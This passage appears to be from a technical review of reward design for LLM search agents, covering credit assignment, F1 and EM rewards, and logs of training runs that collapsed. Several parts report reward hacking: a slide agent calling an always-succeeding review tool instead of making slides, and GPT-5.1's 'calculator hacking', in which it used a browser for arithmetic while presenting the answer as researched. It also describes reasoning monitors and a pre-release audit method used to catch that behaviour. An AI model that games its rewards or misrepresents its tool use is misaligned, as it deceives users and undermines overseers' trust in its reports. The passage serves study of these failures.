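- **Coverage** is the share of sub-questions whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved.
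- **Coverage with dependencies** counts a sub-question only once the agent has also retrieved the evidence for those it depends on.
- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 before that.

The Burma question comes from this study. In one rollout, the agent's first query was "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty". The results included the entries on Naratheinkha and Narathu, and covered the monarch and the dynasty but not the passage that names Narathu as Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3 (0.67). With dependencies it is 1/3 (0.33), because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has established who the father was. If the next search finds the missing passage, both measures reach 1, but plain coverage rises by 0.33 and the stricter version by 0.67, so the stricter version gives the second search more credit.

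Plain coverage gives this crammed query twice as much credit as a search for the monarch alone. That looks undesirable for an agent that should follow a plan, though the query did retrieve two useful pages.

Huang and colleagues then used each signal in two ways. The scalar version adds a quarter of the total progress to the answer's F1, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the agent wrote. The local version leaves the answer's advantage unchanged and adds credit only to the words of each query, based on how the query's progress compares with that of other rollouts at the same search step.

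Suppose five Burma rollouts all answer wrongly, so each has an answer advantage of zero. Their first searches raise coverage by 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. Local credit gives the best query about +0.7 and the worst about −0.7, before an adjustment for length, and gives the wrong answers zero. If the rollouts finish with these same coverage values, scalar credit makes everything in the best-covered rollout more likely, including its wrong answer.

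Average F1 over the seven usual benchmarks was 51.25 with the outcome reward alone. The other results were:

| Signal | Added to the total | Credited to the query | Query credit shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | – |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Local credit did better for every signal. The last column is the best evidence that the location of the credit matters. For that column, Huang and colleagues kept the same amounts of credit but shuffled them among rollouts at the same search step, so a query often received credit computed for another query. Shuffling lowered performance by 2.1 points with coverage and 3.1 points with answer match.

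The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Shuffled coverage credit scored 1.0 point above the outcome-only agent, and shuffled answer-match credit scored 0.9 points below it. Some of the shuffled credit stayed with the right query by chance, which could explain a small gain, but both differences may also be noise. The 1.4-point gap between the two local coverage signals is also doubtful because the dependency rule lowered the coverage score at some point in only 310 (4%) of the 7,680 training trajectories checked.

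Local coverage credit raised F1 by 4.8 points on multi-hop questions and 1.2 on single-fact ones, and it helped on all seven benchmarks. Answer match gave nearly three quarters of the overall gain without needing annotated passages, which makes it attractive to developers who have none.

Little of this benefit came from groups in which every answer scored the same, although researchers often cite such groups as a reason to use process rewards. When Huang and colleagues kept local coverage credit only in these tied groups, F1 was 52.07. When they kept it only in groups whose answers scored differently, F1 was 54.02, almost as high as with credit in all groups. The coverage signal is often tied in the tied groups too. Coverage with dependencies differed between rollouts in only 35 of 183 sampled groups in which every answer scored zero.

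Local credit mainly helped the agent find evidence. On 1,200 held-out questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. Questions with no coverage fell from 616 to 551. At equal coverage, the two agents had similar F1, so there is little sign that the trained agent used its evidence better. This comparison is rough because the questions at a given coverage level weren't the same for both agents. Still, the result makes sense, since the extra credit went only to the queries.

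Coverage can also reward evidence that the agent doesn't need. When asked about the historian Robert Rosenstone's university, both agents found a page naming Caltech and answered correctly. The agent with coverage credit then searched again and retrieved a second annotated passage with the same fact, which raised its coverage from 0.5 to 1.

### When an F1 reward stopped agents from answering

Even the answer term needs care. Xu and colleagues trained the same agents with either EM or F1 as the reward, using PPO. One would expect training on F1 to give the higher F1, but it did worse on both measures:

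| Reward | 7B: EM | 7B: F1 | 3B: EM | 3B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

During training with F1 as the reward, the agent's score dropped sharply because it left more and more questions unanswered. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agent getting the same reward, zero, for no answer as for a wrong one. The problem disappeared when they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered.

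The fix is consistent with this explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. EM also gives zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one, yet the agent trained on EM kept answering. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more, because a partly right answer earns some reward. The equal zeros may explain why an agent that has stopped answering doesn't start again, but not why it stops under F1 in particular. F1 rewards also don't always make agents stop answering. Huang and colleagues used an F1 reward with GRPO, and their outcome-only agent left only 19 of 1,200 questions unanswered.

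Xu and colleagues didn't report EM with the same penalties, so the last row doesn't show that F1 is the better answer term once the agent has to answer. The penalties also have drawbacks. An agent that finds no evidence about Narathu does better to guess a dynasty than to give no answer, and one that already knows the answer still has to search.

Their final agent combined the penalties with the shorter prompt and switched the training algorithm to REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the shorter prompt raised average EM from 0.403 to 0.422, adding the penalties raised it to 0.429, and switching to REINFORCE raised it to 0.442. The penalties gave the smallest of the three gains with this model but the largest with the 3-billion-parameter model, where they contributed 0.024 of a total gain of 0.042.

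### Do the studies disagree about retrieval rewards?

Jin, Yoon and colleagues found little benefit from intermediate retrieval rewards. They tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses with a wrong answer but the right format, provided the reference answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. An agent answering the Burma question would earn this bonus if it retrieved "Pagan dynasty" but answered "Pateikkaya". With GRPO, the bonus changed average EM from 0.382 to 0.385 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.420 to 0.410 for the 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, average EM fell from 0.389 to 0.340 for the smaller model and from 0.434 to 0.419 for the larger one. Larger bonuses made the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent worse. Jin, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, because finding the right page usually leads to the right answer.

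Huang and colleagues' results suggest that where the credit goes explains part of the difference. These are the changes in average EM compared with each study's own agent without the extra credit, in percentage points:

| Study | Source of the credit | Where it goes | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, Yoon and colleagues | Answer string in the results, wrong answers only | Whole trajectory | −4.9 to +0.3 |
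| Huang and colleagues | Answer string in the results | Whole trajectory | +2.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Answer string in the results | Query | +2.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Evidence coverage | Whole trajectory | +2.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Evidence coverage | Query | +3.4 |
| Zhao, Ding and colleagues | GiGPO | Whole trajectory and steps | −2.3 to +3.0 |
| Zhao, Ding and colleagues | IGPO | Search turns | −15.8 to +0.5 |
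| Zhao, Ding and colleagues | Tree-GRPO | Branches | −5.0 to +2.5 |

Where the credit is placed can't fully explain the different results. Huang and colleagues found a gain with similar signals and the credit spread over the whole trajectory, whereas Jin, Yoon and colleagues mostly found losses. Jin, Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus only for wrong answers, so it favoured agents that had found the answer but failed to use it. Their baseline already had a format reward, and their training questions needed fewer steps. Huang and colleagues trained mostly on questions with two to four hops, where partly successful searches are more common and credit for them should matter more.

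IGPO's results show that local credit is also not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues take their signals from the retrieved text, either labelled passages or the answer string, whereas IGPO uses the model's own probabilities, which can be misleading. Most plausibly, credit for individual searches helps when the signal is accurate and is assigned to the right query, and otherwise adds little or does harm.

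A more direct test would keep Jin, Yoon and colleagues' set-up but give their bonus to the query alone. MT-GRPO comes close to this. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes it as sampling several next actions from the same point, rewarding searches whose results contain the answer, and comparing the actions with each other. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, MT-GRPO needs extra sampling at every turn.

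All of these comparisons used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the reward experiments, and copies of Wikipedia. None of the four studies reports how much its main reward comparisons would vary between training runs, so gaps of a point or two could reverse in another run. Huang and colleagues also consulted their seven benchmarks while developing the method, which may have inflated its results. Zhao, Ding and colleagues note that agents can almost always resolve the questions within eight searches, so the questions can show little about how much better credit assignment helps on long investigations.

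## Records of training runs that collapsed or were gamed

Most published experiments describe runs that worked, but a few developers have written up failed runs in detail, including what the agent was doing when its scores fell and which fixes lasted. Most of these records cover only one or two runs, chosen because they failed, so they help explain how failures happen but can't reliably show how often. Training collapse, in which performance falls sharply and the output often breaks down, is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but it can happen even when the agent has no way to game the reward.

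### A search agent that scored well as it got worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the fullest record. It concerns a search agent with 4 billion parameters, and Verma had only one or a few GPUs to train it on. With a reward for correct answers alone, the agent stopped improving around step 2000 and often answered from memory when it should have searched. Verma then built a reward from five terms:

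| Term | Computed from | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The answer and the reference | Wrong answers |
| Grounding, *G* | Overlap between the answer's words and the retrieved passages | Guessing from memory |
| Cost, *C* | Number of tool calls | Excessive searching |
| Redundancy, *D* | Similarity between queries | Repeated searches |
| Invalid actions, *V* | Malformed tool calls | Drift in the output format |

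The first version was a plain weighted sum:

$$R = \text{F1} + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a V$$

Verma logged the run as follows.

| Step | Training score | Held-out EM | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses ran into the length limit |
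| 1416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

Verma writes that reward and accuracy split at step 1302, but the log shows the split by step 1000. Verma also describes an agent that searched a lot, while the log shows about one query per question, which is more consistent with the reward. On the Burma question, an agent could search for the monarch, read the entry on Naratheinkha and answer "Naratheinkha". That answer counts as fully grounded because every word of it appears in the retrieved text. The agent is also penalized for only one search, repeats nothing and makes no malformed calls. Only its F1 score would suffer, because the question asks for a dynasty and Naratheinkha was a king.

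The 6.9-point fall in accuracy is less certain than the collapse. Verma's early checkpoint tests used about 36 questions per benchmark. If the accuracy figures came from tests of that size on six benchmarks, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, slightly more than the fall itself.

After the first collapse, Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it. Training collapsed again at step 1416, and Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause. The second collapse is evidence against the length limit as the root cause, but it doesn't rule out the learning rate, a loss of exploration or GRPO's update rule. The reward is a better explanation for the earlier decline in accuracy, which happened while the agent was still producing usable answers and the training score looked good.

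### A gate on the extra terms

Verma's remedy was to multiply the four auxiliary terms by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot\left(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a V\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose the weights add 0.30 for full grounding and subtract 0.05 per search. Two attempts at the Burma question would then score as follows.

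| Attempt | F1 | Auxiliary terms | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, answers "Naratheinkha" | 0 | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three searches, answers "Pagan dynasty" | 1 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

The correct attempt gets the highest reward with or without the gate. The gate matters more when every attempt in a group fails, because the plain sum would give the highest reward to the well-grounded wrong answer that used the fewest resources, while the gated rewards are all zero.

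Like other multiplied rewards, this one drops the penalties when the answer is wrong, including those for malformed calls. If a trajectory's penalties came to more than about 1.37 after grounding, a perfect answer would earn less than a wrong one, because only the perfect answer's reward would include them. The gate also opens for some wrong answers, such as "Konbaung dynasty", which has an F1 of 0.5 and receives 31% of the auxiliary terms.

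The advantage of this smooth gate over a simple switch is that it separates nearly right answers from wrong ones. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter for GRPO, which uses the reward only as a number that scales the update.

### What Verma's ablations establish

Verma then changed one part of the finished design at a time. The design also included Clip-Cov, a change to the update rule that protects exploration by skipping the tiny share of tokens where the update would most strongly reinforce an already likely choice.

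| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed with many needless tool calls; Verma stopped it around step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but performed worse and declined |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four |
| No grounding term | Ran out of memory around step 618 |
| No cost term | Paused around step 250 |
| No redundancy term | Not yet run |

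These results support the modest claim that the gate improved training. They don't show that it prevents collapse, because training with the plain sum did not collapse here. They also provide little evidence about the individual terms, since none of the three runs that removed one auxiliary term finished. The constant gate's result is puzzling because a gate that never changes only rescales the auxiliary weights, so that run should differ from the plain sum only in those weights. Either the weights matter a great deal or results vary a lot between runs.

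The ablations list only one run per design, so the differences between designs could well come from variation between runs. Verma calculates that, assuming a standard deviation of five points between training runs, it takes about 16 runs of each design to reliably detect a five-point difference and about 99 to detect a two-point difference.

The test scores are uncertain too. One checkpoint of the best agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA with the small test and 55.6% with 500 questions. In two later evaluations with 500 questions per benchmark, the same agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why the results differ. In Verma's main comparison with published results, the 4-billion-parameter agent averages 28.2%, below the 33.9% listed for Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters. The 28.2% may not describe the gated agent, because its scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 61.1%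 and 33.3%, match those Verma gives for a separate run that tested a new description of the search tool.

### When fewer terms did worse

The collapse of the F1-only run counts against concluding from the first record that extra terms are the problem. Verma's explanation is that several terms give the agent several learning signals, which rarely all disappear at once. However, GRPO adds the terms before it computes an advantage, so each rollout gets only one signal. The extra terms can still give different total rewards to rollouts with the same F1, which leaves fewer groups without a signal. With the gate, they do this only when the answers are at least partly right.

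The F1-only agent also spammed tool calls, sending many more queries than the questions needed, often nearly identical ones, without answering any better. Verma attributes this to the missing cost term, since an extra search sometimes helps and rarely hurts when there is no penalty for it. This explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, because the F1-only run lacked all four auxiliary terms and the run that removed only the cost term stopped too early. Other agents have trained on F1 alone without spamming. One of them, in the controlled comparisons, instead left more and more questions unanswered as training went on.

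### Normalising the five terms separately

Verma also tried normalising each term within the group before adding them up. Verma calls this Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and distinguishes it from the GDPO of Liu, Dong and colleagues, which shares the acronym and the basic idea. None of four versions beat the gated sum:

- The first used the five original terms and failed.
- The second used terms for search strategy and became unstable.
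- The third put a gate on the strategy terms, and ran out of memory around step 213 without having learned anything.
- The fourth scored the marginal benefit of the agent's actions within a budget, and had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma gives two reasons. The first is that F1, with equal weights, then matters no more than avoiding similar queries, although a larger weight on F1 might have fixed that. The second is that the terms are correlated, so their separate advantages partly cancel. Correlation alone doesn't cause cancelling, since terms that rise together reinforce each other, but grounding and cost do conflict because an agent that searches more tends to find more support and score worse on cost.

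Verma calls the four runs a "clean negative", but one became unstable and another ran out of memory. The runs show that separate normalisation can fail with five conflicting reward terms. The successful experiments with GDPO used two or three terms, most of which an agent could satisfy together.

In these failed runs, the number of turns per question became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma now saves a checkpoint and intervenes when the turn count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, but notes that this threshold comes from these runs and may not suit others.

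### An agent that reviewed an empty slide deck

An agent trained to make presentations learned a simpler way to avoid the task. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research a topic, write slides and revise them using 14 tools. After each action, the agent earned the change in the deck's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the deck earned another 0.1.

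One of the tools, `review_deck`, reports on the slides made so far. It always succeeds, even when there are no slides.

| Training step | Average quality | Briefs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1000 | 0 | 0% |

By step 300, the agent took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` for its remaining 33 turns. By step 1000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides, receiving 0.01 in reward per call for a total of 0.35. The average training reward kept rising through the collapse, from about −0.66 just before step 200 to about −0.1 after step 400, so that curve alone would not have revealed the problem.

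The paper describes its step reward as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. The reward for the change in quality fits that description, but the bonus does not. A review doesn't change the deck or its potential, yet the agent gains 0.01 each time, so it is rewarded for returning to the same state, like the cyclist riding in circles.

But the bonus can't fully explain the loop, because making slides still earned more reward. A deck with a quality of 0.72 would earn about 0.72 for its slides, 0.1 for finishing and 0.2 for some 20 successful calls, or roughly 1.0. The penalties used in training probably mattered more. They subtracted 1 for a failed call and 2 for unreadable output, so a call that could never fail was attractive even without a bonus. Successful reviews appear as 0.000 in the training log.

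Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also used groups of two, in which the size of the gap between rewards has no effect on GRPO. A review that beat a failed slide by a full point counted the same as a slide that beat a review by a few hundredths.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the success bonus, the groups of two and the lack of any penalty for drifting from the original model. They didn't change these separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. They recommend penalizing the use of tools that only report information, or giving less reward for each repeated use. A search agent would need a milder version, because its main tool only reports information.

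### A grader that overlooked broken tool calls

A lenient language-model judge caused trouble in *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model on a mixture of code repair, terminal work and office tasks such as managing email and calendars. Language-model judgments formed part of the score for the office tasks, and any score of at least 0.70 became a full reward of 1.

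The tool parser rejects calls in the wrong format, so those calls do nothing. At step 93, one office trajectory received the full reward even though the parser had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. At step 95, every office trajectory in the training data contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of turns. The reward then collapsed.

The agent gained nothing from a malformed call, so this is hacking only in a loose sense. A more likely cause is poor credit assignment, where malformed calls were reinforced because they were part of a highly rewarded trajectory. Rounding 0.70 up to 1 would have made this worse by removing the difference between successes with and without malformed calls.

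Zhang, Zhou and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint after each collapse and added another repair:

| Collapse | Restarted from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 per format error, down to zero |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the token budget and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call |

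After the third repair, training stayed stable until step 270. The first repair was limited because the reward can't fall below zero. An attempt with 10 errors and one with 90 both earn nothing, so training can't favour the one with fewer errors. The final rule is also coarse, but it ends the attempt before the model can write more broken calls and be trained on them. Each repair was added to the earlier ones, so the record doesn't show whether the last would have been enough by itself.

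The same project also recorded a collapse that the reward can't explain. Later in training, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of feeding tasks to the model, with the same stricter grading in both runs. When each update used only one of the four task types, in rotation, the office reward fell to zero by step 25 and tool use broke down. Training stayed stable when every update mixed all four. Their explanation is that three updates on other tasks changed the model too much before it returned to office tasks, where it was still learning from attempts by an older version of itself.

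This project didn't use GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused these collapses.

### Collapse without a reward to game

Some researchers argue that the update rule, rather than the reward, is the main cause of collapse in search agents. Their best evidence is that agents collapse even when the reward contains only answer correctness, or answer correctness and a format check.

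In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked how likely a 3-billion-parameter agent was to produce its correct trajectories, a likelihood that training should increase. It barely moved at first, then fell steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the updates became very large and training collapsed. Response length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so the agent was neither rambling nor spamming tool calls.

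To check that the updates were responsible, Deng and colleagues took the model at several points in training and applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time, measuring the change and resetting the model after each one. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. This is good evidence that the updates do harm, although the sample came from only 50 questions.

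They attribute the harm to penalizing good searches in failed trajectories. By step 140, about 60% of failed trajectories began with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct trajectory.

But this can't be the whole mechanism. If two of the three failures in the Burma group open with the same query as the success, the query's advantages add up to 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about 0.58, so training still reinforces it overall. Deng and colleagues' theorem adds a second condition, that the model assigns low probability to the wrong responses. Unlikely text produces larger gradients, so a few improbable failures can outweigh a success that resembles them. As the model becomes less confident, more of its text is improbable, which makes the problem worse.

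Their remedy, LLDS, penalizes updates that make one of the agent's actions less likely overall, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible. It prevented collapse and improved average scores over plain GRPO, with relative gains of 45.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison supports their diagnosis, but any limit on how much training changes the model might also have helped.

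### Punishing good searches less

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GRPO punishes good searches. It counts a search in a failed rollout as probably correct if each document it retrieved was also retrieved in a successful rollout for the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the punished search steps of a 7-billion-parameter agent were probably correct. Human reviewers judged 89 of 100 such steps helpful.

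Their method, CalibAdv, reduces a negative advantage in proportion to the share *c* of a search's documents that successful rollouts also found:

$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1-c)$$

The rollout that drifted to Pateikkaya had an advantage of −0.58. If the successful rollout had also found all three documents from the drifting rollout's first search, two of the three from its second and none from its third, those searches would receive 0, −0.19 and −0.58. Searches that largely repeat an earlier one get the full penalty, so the agent can't lower its penalty by resending a good query.

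CalibAdv makes two further changes. It scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones, and it supplies the marker that opens the model's reasoning instead of training the model to write it. Wu, Xie and colleagues compared the full method with GRPO and LLDS, using F1 and a format check as the only reward:

| Model | GRPO collapsed at | GRPO, F1 | LLDS, F1 | CalibAdv, F1 |
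|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 58 of 205 | 49.2 | 54.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Step 292 of 410 | 49.6 | No usable model | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 40 of 205 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 51.3 |

CalibAdv never collapsed. Its gains over GRPO partly reflect longer training, because the GRPO scores come from the last checkpoint saved before GRPO collapsed. The failure of LLDS on Qwen2.5-3B is surprising, since Deng and colleagues reported their largest gain on a model of that family and size. Wu, Xie and colleagues suggest that the LLDS penalty restricts exploration too much, but differences in set-up could also explain the failure.

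The ablation weakens the claim that punished searches cause the collapse. Wu, Xie and colleagues added the three changes one at a time to the 7-billion-parameter agent and measured the share of outputs that were close to nonsense:

| Training | F1 | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning marker supplied | 52.6 | 7.4% |
| Plus smaller penalties for good searches | 56.3 | 6.7% |
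| Plus balanced advantages on answers | 56.7 | 0% |

Supplying one marker was enough for the agent to finish training. Balancing the advantages on answers removed the remaining nonsense. Protecting good searches gave the largest gain in accuracy but hardly changed the share of nonsense. Identifying the good searches may explain only part of that gain, because halving every negative advantage on search steps scored 55.1, 1.6 points below the full method.

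The update rule can therefore cause collapse even when the reward can't be gamed, although penalizing searches may not be the main reason. The reward was still a problem in the other cases. The slide agent's loop followed directly from what it was rewarded for, and no change to the update rule would teach Verma's agent that a wrong answer is worthless even when it is grounded.

Verma's ablations come closest to separating the two causes. The original run with the plain sum collapsed at step 1302, while the later run with Clip-Cov did not collapse but still declined. If Clip-Cov explains the difference, changing the update rule prevented the collapse but did not fix the flaw in the reward.

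## Observations of trained and released search agents

A finished agent can have habits that the reward never measured and that the training curve therefore doesn't show. To find them, researchers sort the agent's trajectories on test questions by type of fault or, for a released product, sample its conversations with users. These checks have found small agents that keep repeating the same query and a widely used product that opened its web browser just to do arithmetic.

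### An audit of agents trained on answers alone

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, audited agents that had trained only on exact match. (Huang and colleagues' paper has almost the same title.) They kept close to Search-R1's set-up, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and looked for three faults in the agents' trajectories on the seven usual benchmarks:

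- **No search:** the agent answers from memory.
- **Duplicate queries:** the agent sends the same query more than once.
- **Invalid searches:** at least one call has broken markers or a meaningless query, such as a blank space.

An agent would count as faulty if it sent "king of Burma 1171" twice, but not if it reworded the second search as "Burma king 1171", even though that search would probably be just as useless.

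The smaller agent had at least one fault in 23.4% of its trajectories. The paper's other figures imply a rate of about 11% for the larger one. Faulty trajectories did much worse on both measures:

| | 3B, faulty | 3B, clean | 7B, faulty | 7B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 43.2% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Final answer correct (EM) | 19.8% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

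These gaps exaggerate the harm the faults do. An agent that never searches has no retrieved text, so it fails the first measure by definition, even if it answers correctly. Hard questions could also cause both the faults and the failures, because an agent is more likely to repeat a query when its first attempt found nothing.

The smaller agent's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Weighted by the 23.4% fault rate, its two accuracy figures average 44.5%, but the paper gives an overall accuracy of 36.0%. The same weighting gives 59.5% for its two retrieval figures, which matches the paper's overall retrieval figure. At least one of the accuracy figures must therefore be wrong or measure something different.

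When the agent failed to retrieve the answer, its trajectory had none of the three faults about two thirds of the time for the smaller model and four fifths of the time for the larger one. Removing all the faults would therefore leave most retrieval failures in place. The audit checks only whether a trajectory is well-formed, so an agent that sends a single valid query about the wrong king passes it.

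### Training search first and answers second

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent earns 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved and 0 otherwise, whatever it answers. In the second, it earns only exact match. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| | Answer reward only | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
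|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty trajectories | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Final answer correct (EM) | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an answer-only reward doesn't teach good searching, but their own second stage used an answer-only reward and halved the fault rate. How tidily an agent searches after training with this reward seems to depend heavily on its starting point. Qian and colleagues similarly found that the starting model often determines whether a planning reward works.

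The first stage has to end early because accuracy dropped abruptly after about 50 steps, even as retrieval kept improving. Wang and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the retrieval reward, but accuracy may have dropped simply because nothing in that stage rewards a correct answer. When they started the second stage from step 100 or 200 instead, the agent needed much more training to recover, and training was less stable. The retrieval reward is also easy to satisfy by accident. A search for "Burmese dynasties" would probably return the words "Pagan dynasty" and earn the full reward without identifying either king.

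The ablations test whether the stages themselves matter. The last column leaves out the noisy Bamboogle benchmark.

| Training, 3-billion-parameter model | Average EM | Average EM without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| Retrieval and answer rewards together, equal weights | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| Two stages | 0.363 | 0.366 |
| Two stages, first one also penalises faults | 0.347 | 0.354 |
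| Two stages, first one rewards the share of documents containing the answer | 0.354 | 0.362 |

About half of DeSA's gain over the answer-only agent comes from Bamboogle. Without Bamboogle, training in two stages beats training on the simple sum of the same two rewards by 0.009, which is small enough to be variation between training runs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DeSA raised average EM from 0.396 to 0.418.

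The most useful result for a developer may be that penalising trajectories with faults by 0.2 produced a less accurate agent than the plain retrieval reward did, even though the penalty directly targeted the audited behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the agent's behaviour more stable but limited how much it could improve its retrieval.

Moonshot AI also phases out extra reward terms when training Kimi K2.5, a released model whose planner can hand subtasks to sub-agents working in parallel. The planner's reward combines the result of the whole task with two extra terms, one for creating sub-agents and one for the subtasks they finish. Without the first, the planner can settle into doing everything itself, one step at a time. The second is meant to keep it from earning reward by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot lowers the weights of both terms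 to zero over the course of training.

A reward for finished subtasks can also be exploited, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish. Phasing out the reward removes the incentive to create them, but the planner may keep creating them, because training on results alone discourages needless delegation only if it leads to fewer correct answers.

### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in November 2025, learned to use its browser tool for calculations while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this behaviour calculator hacking. In a December 2025 post on testing models with production conversations, it traced the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and wrote that calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour.

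OpenAI hasn't published the faulty reward, but a small bonus for calling the tool could have this effect. Suppose a user asks how many years passed between 1174 and 1287, and each attempt earns 1 for a correct answer plus 0.05 for a successful browser call. The model can subtract without help, so nearly all of its attempts are correct, and those that open the browser earn 1.05. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of attempts, so when every answer is right, the size of the bonus cancels and training favours the browser as strongly as it would with a larger bonus. Typing the calculation into the browser is also safer than a real search, because it can't return a misleading page. The slide-making agent similarly learned to review an empty deck on every turn.

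A bonus like this would explain the browser call but not the pretence of having searched. That could come from another reward term, such as a judge model that gives higher scores to answers that look researched. A test like the one in Search-G1 might detect this behaviour, because deleting the browser's output would rarely change an answer the model could work out by itself.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the next model, GPT-5.2, shows the size of the problem. OpenAI ran monitors over the models' reasoning in a large sample of user traffic to find responses that misrepresented what the model had thought or done. The monitors flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The rate for the original GPT-5 was only slightly above 1.6%, as one would expect if a specific fault in GPT-5.1's training caused most of the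 rise.

OpenAI later tested whether it could have found the habit before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take real conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
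4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a grader model with fixed instructions.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

When the audit was applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series. The method has thus passed one test, on a fairly common behaviour, which they call limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

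### The habit in later models

OpenAI kept measuring calculator hacking after GPT-5.1, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes it among the tests for deception as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model does this because a calculation counts as using the tool but leaves it with no source to cite. OpenAI concluded from the whole set of estimates that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misbehaviour.

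Williams and colleagues then compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its actual traffic in March 2026. They had revised the forecasting software after the release, but they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. These are the behaviours most relevant to an agent that uses tools, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
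| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
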